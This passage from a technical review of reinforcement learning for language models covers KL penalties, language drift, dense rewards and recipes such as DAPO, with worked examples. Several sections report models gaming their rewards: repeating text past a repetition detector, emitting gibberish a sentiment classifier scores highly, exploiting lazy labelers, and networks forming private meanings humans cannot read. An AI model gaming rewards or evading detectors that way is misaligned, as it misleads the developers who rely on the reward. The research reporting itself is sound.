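Most of these remedies rely on an outcome reward to stop the generator from exploiting step rewards, but a response can repeat itself for pages and still end in the correct answer. Cheng and colleagues observed this in a run that used the minimum and checked the answers to a tenth of the problems, but gave the process scores double weight. Until training step 360, the long, repetitive responses were all wrong. At step 361, some ended in the right answer, and the answer checker gave them full reward. By step 365, accuracy had collapsed.

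The researchers then tried giving such responses 0 instead of 1. Their detector looked for long, repeated stretches of text, and the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed. The process reward model also missed the repetition because its training data contained no examples of it.

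## What counts as unnatural text and why rewards produce it

Repetition is only one way text can be unnatural. Text can also be improbable under the reference model or ungrammatical, its words can carry meanings that people don't know about, or readers can find it odd. Each of these four faults can occur without the others, and the usual measure of each misses some cases.

| Fault | Example with no other fault | Usual measure | What the measure misses |
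|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable | A mystery about notes reading "DUCK!" ends with a note reading "Goose" | Perplexity under the reference model | Whether the surprise is a good one |
| Ungrammatical | "The bouquet of roses were on the altar" | Comparison with a corrected sentence | Grammatical nonsense |
| Changed meaning | "Mike has a hat", as a private signal for something else | How well people understand the message | Small changes that people can still guess |
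| Odd to readers | "They were happy", twenty times in a row | Readers' ratings | Sameness across many texts |

### Improbable text and text that is too probable

*Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) scored the passages of a human-written story for originality. In the story, someone slips notes reading "DUCK!" under the doors of an apartment building. One door stays closed until the end, when a woman comes out holding a note that reads "Goose." For each passage, the researchers had GPT-4 continue the story 20 times from each earlier point and counted how many continuations contained a similar turn of plot. The ending scored 13.82 for originality, while a predictable passage in the middle scored 3.00.

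Human-written stories scored higher on this measure than stories by GPT-4 or LLaMA-3. The researchers also had GPT-4 write 100 endings for a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's endings resembled this, and in 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left. A generator that stays close to text to which a model assigns high probability will rarely write Kafka's ending, even though nothing is wrong with it.

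Perplexity also measures a story's plot and wording together. When LLaMA-3 paraphrased ten human-written stories without changing what happened in them, their perplexity fell by 15% but their originality scores fell by only 4%. A generator can therefore lower its perplexity by telling the same story in more ordinary words.

Text can also be too probable. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 write stories using several methods of choosing the next word, and asked people to rate them for fluency and naturalness. They then measured each story's information content, which is its negative log-probability, and compared it with the model's average for the same prompt, called its entropy. Human-written stories and the best-rated generated ones clustered around this average. The worst-rated stories tended to contain much less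 information, which means they were too predictable. The most extreme case they mention is in machine translation, where the most probable output is often an empty string.

Natural text therefore has a typical range of perplexity, and a reward that always favours lower values will eventually push text below that range. Most of the methods in the experiment favour probable words, so the experiment gives better evidence about overly predictable text than about overly surprising text. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) adds that the relationship may differ in models trained further to suit human preferences.

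### Ungrammatical text

Many people would miss the mistake in the bouquet sentence because "were" comes right after "roses". A language model can miss such mistakes too, for other reasons. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues explain in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) that a sentence's probability depends both on how likely people are to express its message and on whether they express it correctly. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge" because people seldom write about more than one moon.

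Hu and colleagues pooled sentences from five English test sets and checked how well scores based on probability could separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best score would rank a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores adjusted for sentence length did somewhat better than raw probability.

Comparing a correct and an incorrect version of the same sentence works better, because both convey the same message. The models assigned a higher probability to the correct version in about 80% of such pairs. But to check a generator's grammar this way, someone first has to write a corrected version of each suspect sentence. The check also misses nonsense that is grammatical. For example, "The multiplicity doesn't know the bounty off the bounty", from Ammanabrolu and colleagues' story system, has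 no obvious grammatical mistake to correct.

### Fluent text with a changed meaning

Researchers who study language drift distinguish changes in form from changes in meaning. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained pairs of networks to play a game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener uses the description to choose the right one. Both earn a reward when the listener succeeds.

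They measured drift in form by the log-probability of the message under an ordinary language model. This averaged about −8.6 before training on the reward. When the speaker was trained on the reward alone, the average fell to −442, and the speaker wrote messages such as "it is camping" followed by a long run of "camping". They measured drift in literal meaning by the probability of the message under a model that was also given the picture. This can catch errors such as another speaker's message that put a tent "in the tree" when the tent was on the ground.

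Neither measure would detect the problem with "Mike has a hat". In that experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. But Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a human listener had to guess, while the trained listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sentence had taken on a private meaning between the two networks, such as a yellow hat or darker pixels.

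They detected this by comparing the trained listener with human listeners. When training changed only how the speaker chose its captions, the trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When training also changed how both networks processed pictures, the trained listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. This test can miss a small drift because people start out as better listeners, and the drift shows only once the trained listener overtakes them. When the speaker picked captions at random, people succeeded 81% of the time and the trained listener 74%.

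Sullivan and Koller (2026) found in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that reasoning traces also change in both form and meaning when only the final answer earns a reward.

### Text that readers find odd

Readers immediately notice a sentence repeated twenty times in a row, although its perplexity is low. They are much less likely to notice a fault that is visible only across many texts. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examines 20,000 stories from four current models and finds that 88.3% contain at least one of 11 words, including names, places and professions. Someone who reads a single story about Elias in his lighthouse may enjoy it and have no reason to rate it low.

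The words appear in only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the later training data of one model, OLMo 3, so the sameness isn't simply copied from that data. The paper suggests that training to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content may be the cause, but doesn't test this.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that stories from ten models resembled one another more than human-written stories did. The most advanced models tended towards one generic story. Telling the models what to avoid, or making their choice of words more random, did little to help.

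### When only the German translation earns a reward

The clearest demonstration that an ordinary goal reward can ruin a language comes from a translation game in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019). One network translated French sentences into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both networks had already learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks. The game used photograph captions with human translations in all three languages.

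The first network learned by REINFORCE. Its reward was the log-probability that the second network gave to the correct German caption after reading the English message. The second network learned by predicting the correct German. The reward did not score the English directly, and the researchers used the human English captions only to measure how far the messages had drifted. They measured this with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words and short phrases also occur in a human version.

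| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second network only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both networks, reward for the German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| The same, with an image reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| The same, with a language-model reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| The same, with both extra rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With a reward for the German only, German BLEU rose by about 8 points while English BLEU fell by about 15. The drift in the English accounts for little of the German improvement. Training the second network on captions, with the first network unchanged, had already raised German BLEU by 6 points, and letting the English change added only 2 more.

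One caption described an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The first network's message was "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The message omits "man", but the second network still wrote the German word for it. Without a length limit, the first network would have written even longer messages, because nothing in its training encouraged it to stop and it tended to repeat the same word. Lee and colleagues therefore capped each English message at the length of the French sentence, so their results come from a setting that already limited repetition.

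Some words also changed their meaning. One trained pair of networks used "punk" for "child", in 15 of the 35 development captions whose human English version contained "child". The word never had this meaning in the training data, so this usage must have developed during the game.

### What the extra rewards recovered

The language-model reward adds a multiple of the English message's log-probability under a separate language model. When that model was trained on Wikipedia articles, the reward recovered about 9 of the 15 lost points of English BLEU. The image reward uses another network to score how well the message matches the photograph. Alone, it recovered less than 2 points, but the two rewards together recovered about 11.

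German BLEU also rose, so better communication did not require strange English. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards helped by narrowing the range of messages the first network had to search.

A language model trained on image captions worked even better than one trained on Wikipedia. Together with the image reward, it brought English BLEU to 26.24, close to the original 27.18. Part of this gain may come from learning how captions are usually written, since BLEU compares the messages with human captions.

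The evidence for the image reward is reasonable but not conclusive. With the Wikipedia model, it raised English BLEU by about 2 points on average over three runs, but the runs varied by 1 to 2 points. The significance test compared sentences from a single run of each version, so it doesn't account for differences between runs. However, English BLEU also rose by 1.1 to 1.2 points with each of the other three language models.

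Word frequencies help explain why the two rewards work better together. With the German reward alone, the first network used common words such as "a" and "the" too rarely, possibly because they do little to distinguish one caption from another. It used more distinct words than the human captions across the whole set (3,197 against 3,046), but fewer in each sentence (9.2 against 11.9) because it repeated itself.

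The language-model reward had the opposite effect, making the network overuse common tokens, especially quotation marks, which are frequent in many text collections but rare in captions. The network also left out descriptive detail. In a test on talk transcripts, the network trained only on the German reward produced 32% of the adjectives in the human versions. Adding the language-model reward lowered this to 21%, and adding the image reward as well raised it to 33%. In the caption about the old man, the language-model reward restored "man" but lost "black", and the image reward restored "black".

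The version without the image reward also wrote English that was slightly more probable under the language model but further from the human translation, so anyone choosing by perplexity alone would have picked the worse version.

Lee and colleagues also tried giving the language-model reward after every word instead of once per sentence. They report, without figures, that this did worse, and suggest that the network learned mainly from the frequent fluency feedback and too little from the reward for the German, which came only at the end.

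If each word was credited with all later rewards, the change should not have affected which policy was best. The words' log-probabilities add up to the sentence's log-probability, so with γ = 1 and the same weight, the total is the same either way. The problem may therefore have been in how the network learned. Or the update may have credited each word only with its own probability, which would favour common words even when they led to a worse sentence. The paper doesn't specify how it assigned credit.

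### Three causes

Some unnatural text appears because a bonus gives a step the wrong amount of reward, as when emoji earned reward in Gao and colleagues' training run. Exact potential-based shaping removes this cause.

Lee and colleagues' basic version had no step bonus, so a step bonus can't explain its strange English. Their reward depended little on wording. "Punk" worked as well as "child" if the second network learned to translate both as "Kind".

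An indifferent reward does nothing to correct accidental shifts towards bad wording, though it doesn't push the generator towards them. Suppose the harbour scene has four possible last events. "They marry" has a probability of 0.15, the garbled "They marry marry" has 0.05, the quarrel has 0.50 and Tom's departure has 0.30. Both versions of the wedding earn a reward of 1. Averaged over all possible draws, the REINFORCE update raises the score of the normal sentence three times as much as that of the garbled one, because the generator draws it three times as often. But if the generator draws the garbled sentence, a single update with the same oversized step as before brings both sentences to a probability of about 0.165. After that, the reward does nothing to make the normal sentence more likely than the garbled one again.

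Real rewards are rarely exactly equal for natural and unnatural text, and a small advantage can add up over many updates. Lee and colleagues note that repetition may help communication, much as a person might repeat a word on a bad telephone line. Leaving out "the" barely lowers the reward if the second network can supply the German article without it. Exact shaping would not help with either problem.

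Dense feedback can cause unnatural text in another way, even when the designer has set a sensible reward for every step. It can lead a generator, through a series of small improvements, to text it would almost never have written before. Dense feedback is meant to do this, and it is useful when the new text is a correct proof or an original plot. But text that only resembles the goal may earn just as high a reward.

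### Learning to write one particular sentence

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* tests this with an exact target, a line from a film that compares life to a box of chocolates. A pass-or-fail reward gives credit only if the model's output contains the line, with a deduction for extra text. A graded reward uses the edit distance D, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the target:

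reward = max(0, 1 − D/n)

Here n is the length of the longer string. Suppose the target is "they marry", which has ten characters. The output "they mqrry" needs one change and gets a reward of 0.9. The output "they wed" keeps the meaning but needs five changes, so it gets 0.5. The reward is therefore higher for a misspelling than for a good paraphrase.

The table shows how often four models produced the film line before and after training.

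| Model | Before training | Pass-or-fail reward | Edit-distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The graded reward made the most difference for Qwen3-1.7B, which rarely wrote the line at first. Qwen2-7B wrote it often enough to learn from either reward. Qwen3-8B never wrote it in 10,000 attempts before training, and neither reward taught it to. The paper concludes that dense rewards can teach behaviour that a model had almost no chance of producing, but its string experiments support this only when the model already wrote the line a few times in a thousand attempts.

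The graded reward, based on edit distance, did worse than the pass-or-fail reward when the model could already write the line some of the time. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B until it wrote the line 14% of the time. Pass-or-fail training then raised this to 98.7%, while training with the graded reward produced fewer exact matches. They suggest that the graded reward gives too little extra credit for the exact line over a close approximation. For example, the target contains "youre" without an apostrophe. Under the formula as printed, a model that spells the word correctly still gets 0.986, compared with 0 under the pass-or-fail reward, so the graded reward gives it little reason to copy the mistake.

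The paper reports a similar experiment with a competition problem whose answer is 117. A seven-billion-parameter model solved it 3.9% of the time before training and 10.2% after training on the answer alone. The graded reward gave up to 0.6 for reaching five milestones, and also 0.6 for answering 118, which results from counting one solution twice. After training with this reward, the model solved the problem 92.2% of the time.

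The low starting rate can't fully explain why the pass-or-fail reward did so badly here. Qwen2-7B wrote the film line only 3.5% of the time at first and still learned it almost perfectly from a pass-or-fail reward.

The researchers also trained a version of the model to avoid the correct answer before reinforcement learning began. With the graded reward, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the correct answer. Since 0.6 is the most a wrong solution can receive, almost all of its attempts must have been near misses by the end of training.

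Partial credit is less useful when a high score doesn't mean the text is close to the goal. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained models to write programs and compared a reward for passing every test with one for the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, partial credit sped up early learning, but the final success rates were almost the same (40.9% with partial credit, 40.6% without). For another model, partial credit lowered the final rate from 46.4% to 44.2%. A crude program can pass many tests and still need a complete rewrite, while a nearly correct one can fail many tests because of one small mistake.

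*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports more success with families of coding problems that models had never solved despite many attempts. After a long period with almost no reward, some models suddenly reached near-perfect accuracy during training. The method began with dense rewards but also used other aids, such as replaying earlier attempts and presenting problems in a planned order, so dense rewards may not explain all of the improvement.

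The film line is good English, but most of the models in the target-string experiments almost never wrote it before training. They were presumably just as unlikely to write a garbled version of it. A KL penalty discourages the generator from learning to write either.

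## Penalising distance from the original model

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) traces the KL penalty to KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes its reward while staying close to a policy chosen in advance. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) applied KL control to networks that generate sequences, beginning with tunes.

### Melodies and molecules

Their first network learned to predict the next note from 30,000 songs. Its melodies were usually dull, and 63.3% of its notes were part of excessive repetitions of a single note. The researchers therefore wrote a reward based on a composition textbook. It favoured melodies that stay in key, start on the home note and return to short motifs, and it deducted 100 points each time a note repeated too often.

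They knew that these rules describe good music incompletely. So they kept a frozen copy of the original network, ρ, and trained the new policy π to maximize

E[r] / c − KL(π ‖ ρ)

For each note a, the generator receives the reward r/c + log ρ(a | s) − log π(a | s). Multiplying this reward by c doesn't change which policy is best, so c plays the same role as the penalty strength β.

In all three versions of the method that Jaques and colleagues tried, excessive repetition fell to 0.03% of notes or less, and the share of notes belonging to a motif rose from 5.9% to between 69% and 76%. They also trained a network on the rules alone. Its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the original network, or a probability of about 0.026, which is what each of the 38 possible actions would get if the original network had no preference among them. The three versions, which used the original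 network's probabilities, all stayed above this level.

In 192 comparisons, listeners significantly preferred the melodies of all three versions to those of the original network. The comparisons did not include the network trained on the rules alone, so they are better evidence for the rules than for the penalty.

The researchers also trained a network to write molecules as strings of characters, with a reward for valid, drug-like molecules that are easy to make. The share of valid strings rose from 30.3% to 35.8%. But the network could also earn reward by writing "N" over and over or a long chain of carbon atoms, so the researchers had to deduct reward for strings that were shorter, or had longer runs of carbon, than any in the training data. Even then, the network tended to write simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and the average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The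 original network already gave carbon a high probability, so a penalty for distance from that network did little to discourage carbon-heavy molecules.

### Cheerful continuations from GPT-2

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to a large language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In one set of tasks, GPT-2 read an excerpt from a novel and wrote 24 more tokens, which had to be cheerful or vividly descriptive. People picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. GPT-2 then trained by PPO on the reward

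R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

where x is the excerpt and y the continuation. Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because the sum runs over every possible text. But the log ratio in this formula is easy to compute for a single text, and its average over the texts that the policy writes equals the divergence. It also splits into one term per token, β[log π(token) − log ρ(token)], so the generator gets feedback on every token even when the goal reward arrives only at the end.

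In the harbour scene, the log-ratio penalty lowers the reward for endings that have become more common and slightly raises it for those that have become rarer. After one update, the probabilities of the wedding, the quarrel and Tom's departure were 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23 under the policy, compared with 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 under the reference model. The log ratios are 0.83, −0.48 and −0.27. With β = 0.1, the reward for the wedding falls from 1 to 0.92, while the reward for the quarrel rises from 0 to 0.05.

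Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target distance and adjusted β after each batch:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1e)

If the target is 10 and the divergence is 15, the limit reduces e from 0.5 to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At that rate β takes about 35 batches to double. The targets were 10 for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. A divergence of 10 means that a typical continuation by the trained model is about 22,000 times as likely under that model as under the original, so the penalty still allowed a large change.

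The researchers also tested removing the penalty, using a classifier of Amazon reviews as the reward for cheerfulness. They print six continuations of three unrelated excerpts, and all six read "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave this text a 99.97% probability of being positive. Using a bonus for variety instead of the penalty produced different gibberish with an equally high score.

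With the same classifier and the penalty, the continuations were readable but sometimes gushing ("I love this. I love this whole room."). Training with a reward model learned from people's choices worked better. In one excerpt, three people walk up to a constable at a police station, and the trained GPT-2 continues with the constable smiling and waving them in. Labelers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's in 88% of comparisons for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness.

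Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It encourages variety, encourages coherence, which the labelers' instructions leave out, and keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. A reward model trained only on comparisons of sensible sentences may give a run of adverbs almost any score. Alabdulkarim and colleagues later used the same penalty with GPT-2.

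### The best policy under the penalty

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, give a short proof of the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Without the prompt, the formula is π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The divergence of any policy π from π* is

KL(π ‖ π*) = E[log π(y) − log ρ(y) − r(y)/β + log Z]

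= log Z − (1/β) E[r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y))]

where E is an average over texts that π writes. The last average is the penalised reward, so

penalised reward = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the single best policy.

The penalty contains π itself, which changes during training, and this adds an extra term to the update. The proof shows that this term averages zero because probabilities always sum to 1, so training can treat the penalty like any other reward.

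The same fact can lead to a programming error. If a program adds the log ratio as a separate term beside the reward and differentiates it directly on texts freshly sampled from the policy, its gradient averages zero, so the penalty has no effect. GRPO adds its penalty as a separate term, so how it estimates the divergence matters. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes that Tang and Munos (2025) identified biases in some of the estimates in use.

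Suppose a generator can write only three texts. The first is ordinary but misses the goal, with a probability of 0.9 under the original model and a reward of 0. The second is ordinary and reaches the goal, with a probability of 0.099 and a reward of 1. The third is odd, with a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1.5, which includes an extra shaped reward, perhaps for repeated engagements. The table shows the best policy for three values of β, the strength of the penalty.

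| β | Ordinary, misses the goal | Ordinary, reaches the goal | Odd, extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.2 | 5.2% | 84.4% | 10.4% |
| 0.5 | 54.5% | 44.3% | 1.2% |

At β = 0.1, the odd text gets most of the probability even though the reference model almost never writes it. At β = 0.5, the generator rarely writes the odd text but misses the goal more than half the time. The odd text is more likely than the good one when exp(0.5/β) exceeds 99, or when β is below about 0.109. The text that misses the goal becomes the most likely when β is above about 0.453. A designer would have to choose β between these two thresholds, usually without knowing the reference model's probabilities.

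Exact potential-based shaping would remove the odd text's extra 0.5 reward, while the penalty only offsets it by an amount that depends on β. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so adding large step bonuses weakens the penalty's effect unless the designer also raises β.

The table describes the ideal result, which a real run may not reach. In a smaller experiment with the review classifier, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward at several distances from the reference model. After 2 million continuations, their policies were well short of these estimates, but longer training closed most of the gap.

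### Likely text and varied text

The KL penalty is the sum of two simpler incentives. Because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference,

−β KL(π ‖ ρ) = β E[log ρ(y)] + β H(π)

The first term rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. The second rewards the policy's entropy, H(π) = −E[log π(y)], which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many texts. Lee and colleagues' language-model reward corresponds to the first term alone, and the variety bonus that led Ziegler and colleagues' model to produce gibberish corresponds to the second.

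The three texts show why each term needs the other. This table uses β = 0.2.

| Added to the reward | Ordinary, misses the goal | Ordinary, reaches the goal | Odd, extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reward for likely text | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Bonus for variety | 0.05% | 7.6% | 92.4% |
| Both (the KL penalty) | 5.2% | 84.4% | 10.4% |

A bonus for variety alone treats all texts as equally ordinary. The odd text has the highest reward, so it remains the most likely at any β. With thousands of garbled texts for every sensible one, the generator would write garbled text nearly all the time.

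The reward for likely text puts all the probability on the text with the highest total. At β = 0.2 that is the good text, but at β = 0.1 it would be the odd text, which would get all of the probability instead of 60%. A generator that can write a million different weddings would likewise settle on a single one, a drawback that is easy to miss at β = 0.2 with only three texts to choose from.

One version of Sequence Tutor used only the reward for likely text. Its best policy always makes the same choice in the same situation, so Jaques and colleagues restored some variety after training by drawing notes at random, in proportion to their exponentiated scores. Listeners liked this version's melodies about as much as those of the best version with the full penalty. So a designer can sometimes add variety after training, at least in short melodies.

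### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the main reason for the penalty is to preserve variety. Without it, reinforcement learning only maximises reward, so if one text has the highest reward, the best policy writes that text every time. They call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and it would still be a fault, because a good text generator should be able to write more than one good text.

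In their interpretation, the reference model is a prior, a set of beliefs about what text to expect before any evidence. The reward is evidence about which texts are good, and the best penalised policy is the posterior, the beliefs updated with that evidence.

The match is exact if β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reader accepts the text. Suppose that readers accept the wedding at the harbour as a happy ending 90% of the time, the quarrel 10% and the departure 20%. Multiplying these figures by the original probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 gives 0.18, 0.05 and 0.06. Rescaling these products to sum to 1 gives the wedding a probability of 62%, the quarrel 17% and the departure 21%. By Bayes' rule, these are the probabilities of each ending given that a reader has accepted it. With β = 0.5, the evidence counts twice, as if two readers had accepted the ending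 independently, and the wedding's probability rises to 91%.

Korbak and colleagues find this view useful because it separates cases where the designer defined the wrong target from cases where training missed the right one. In the three-text example with β = 0.1, a generator that writes the odd text 60% of the time has learned its target perfectly, so more training would not help.

They also suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for adjusting language models. They argue that maximizing reward without the divergence penalty makes text degenerate, while some methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. This argument is persuasive for open-ended writing. It is weaker where one good answer is enough, as in translation, though they point out that a generator's full range of answers can also indicate its uncertainty. It is also weaker when many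 outputs earn the same reward. If every story with a wedding earns exactly 1, a policy can be optimal and still produce a great variety of stories.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view doesn't offer a way to choose β. They also acknowledge that it doesn't explain why the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training, a pattern Bai and colleagues observed in 2022.

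### Faults that the penalty misses

A penalty for distance preserves the original model's flaws as well as its strengths. One version of Sequence Tutor mixed the original network's probabilities directly into each choice, and its melodies still contained runs of the same note, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to the original network's strong tendency to repeat notes. Similarly, if a generator already writes too many stories about Elias in his lighthouse, the penalty does not discourage it from writing another.

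The penalty also discourages good surprises. If the reference model considers an ending as strange as Kafka's a million times less likely than a routine one, the strange ending needs a reward 1.38 higher than the routine one to become equally likely at β = 0.1, and 6.9 higher at β = 0.5. The penalty is the same for a garbled ending of the same probability, so only the reward can distinguish it from the good one.

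Because the penalty adds up over tokens, it works best against text that is strange throughout. If each of 200 tokens is e² times (about 7 times) less likely than an ordinary one, the penalty rises by 40 at β = 0.1. A single phrase that is 22,000 times less likely raises it by only 1. If that phrase reliably adds 2 to the reward, the best policy will use it often, and the rest of the text can stay ordinary. Long repetitions can also receive a small penalty, since they soon become predictable.

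Fluent text can still be bad in other ways. Ziegler and colleagues once introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training still pulled the model towards natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write it in response to every excerpt. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

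Their summarization models had a milder problem. With the penalty, the model trained on news articles copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time, and the one trained on Reddit posts did so 71% of the time. Copied sentences are natural and usually true, and the researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original model. But the labelers also preferred these summaries to ones written by people, in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers were just checking for copied text because it was quick. The model could exploit this flaw in the reward while still writing natural sentences.

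### Recipes without the penalty

According to Lambert, training on human preferences usually uses a fixed reference model, most often the one that has already learned to follow instructions. The reference can also be an earlier stage of the same reinforcement learning run, in which case the penalty limits only the drift since that stage. In direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model, the penalty is part of the loss, and Lambert notes that β stays fixed.

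Reasoning models have moved away from this penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops it on the grounds that a model learning to write long solutions has to move far from where it started. The reward comes from a rule that compares the final answer with the known one, so there is no reward model whose errors could be exploited. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 50% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO.

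Those scores don't show whether dropping the penalty helped. *DAPO* reports the effect of five other changes, added one at a time, and together they account for the whole rise from 30% to 50%. The problems that the penalty is meant to prevent still occurred. In early runs, the policy's entropy fell quickly until some groups of answers were nearly identical, and very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words.

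*DAPO* deals with each problem separately. To preserve variety, it raises the upper limit on how much one update can multiply a token's probability from the usual 1.2 to 1.28, and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. This gives rare tokens slightly more room. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to nearly 1. *DAPO* also gives every token equal weight in the update, so that gibberish in a long answer counts in full. Finally, it deducts reward from answers longer than 16,384 tokens. The deduction reaches 1 at 20,480 tokens, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5.

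None of these measures compares the text with the reference model. The limit on each update only restricts how far the new policy moves from the one that generated the latest batch, so small changes can accumulate. If a token's probability rises by a fifth with each batch, it can go from 0.001 to more than 0.5 in 35 batches.

*UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write extremely long solutions, follows *DAPO* in removing the KL penalty. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses *DAPO* with no KL term in every stage of its reinforcement learning. According to the paper, *DAPO*'s higher upper clipping limit helps because a rare success, such as a repair that passes every test, can then have a larger effect on the policy.

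*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) instead keeps a penalty but changes the measure of distance. The usual divergence, KL(π ‖ ρ), rises only slightly when the policy stops producing one of several ways of writing an answer. The reverse, KL(ρ ‖ π), grows without limit as the policy's probability of any output that the reference model produces approaches zero, so it protects variety more strongly. To stop answers from becoming too similar, the paper uses the reverse form and also a symmetrical measure that compares both models with their average.

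### Staying close without a penalty

Training can work without the penalty partly because reinforcement learning tends to change the model less than other training does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a three-billion-parameter model, with different settings, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Some copies learned by GRPO, with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty, while others learned by imitating written solutions. The researchers then tested the copies on unrelated skills that the original model already had.

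The models trained by reinforcement learning kept their earlier skills almost intact. Those trained by imitation lost more of these skills as they improved at the new task, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp loss. How far a model diverged from the original, measured on the new task, predicted the loss well. A simple curve relating the two accounted for 71% of the variation in loss among the language models and 96% in a small experiment with images of digits.

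Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to who writes the training texts. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, to which it already assigns fairly high probability, while imitation can move it towards solutions it would never have written. To test this, they trained a model only on its own correct answers, and it behaved much like GRPO. A method that used wrong answers but took all its examples from outside the model behaved like imitation.

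They also prove that when rewards are 0 or 1, policy-gradient training under idealized conditions ends at the policy that diverges least from the starting model among those that always earn 1. When the model can represent every mixture of texts, this policy is the starting model with the texts that earn 0 removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. In the three-text example, if the odd text also earned exactly 1, the good text would end at 99% and the odd one at 1%. As β shrinks towards zero, training with a KL penalty leads to the same result.

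In the proof, training alternates between filtering out the model's failures and fitting the policy to what remains, which is not quite how ordinary REINFORCE updates work. In the harbour scene with a normal and a garbled wedding, the average update raised the normal sentence's score three times as much as the garbled one's, so its lead would grow beyond the original 3 to 1. Without a penalty, training therefore tends to favour the likelier of two equally rewarded texts even more than the theorem predicts, although a few unlucky draws can reverse this. This tendency helps keep the text grammatical but reduces its variety, which is consistent with the rapid fall in entropy that *DAPO* reports.

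These results are compatible with *DAPO*'s claim that reasoning models move far from their starting point. Reinforcement learning tends to find a policy closer to the original model than imitation does, but even the closest policy that solves a hard problem may be far from that model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether models kept old skills but did not test whether their writing stayed readable, and they caution that much larger models and other kinds of text may behave differently.

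The theorem also depends on the reward having only two values. With the original reward of 1.5, only the odd text earns the maximum, so training without a penalty would move towards writing it every time. Dropping the penalty is therefore riskier with step bonuses than with a reward that only checks the answer.

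## Mixing reward training with imitation of human text

Besides using a KL penalty, which compares the generator with a frozen copy of itself, a designer can keep the language ordinary by continuing to train the generator on human-written text while it learns from reward. Most generators first learn by imitation, which raises the probability of each next token in human-written text. Imitation usually stops when reward training begins, but the two can also run together or alternate.

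### A summarizer with two losses

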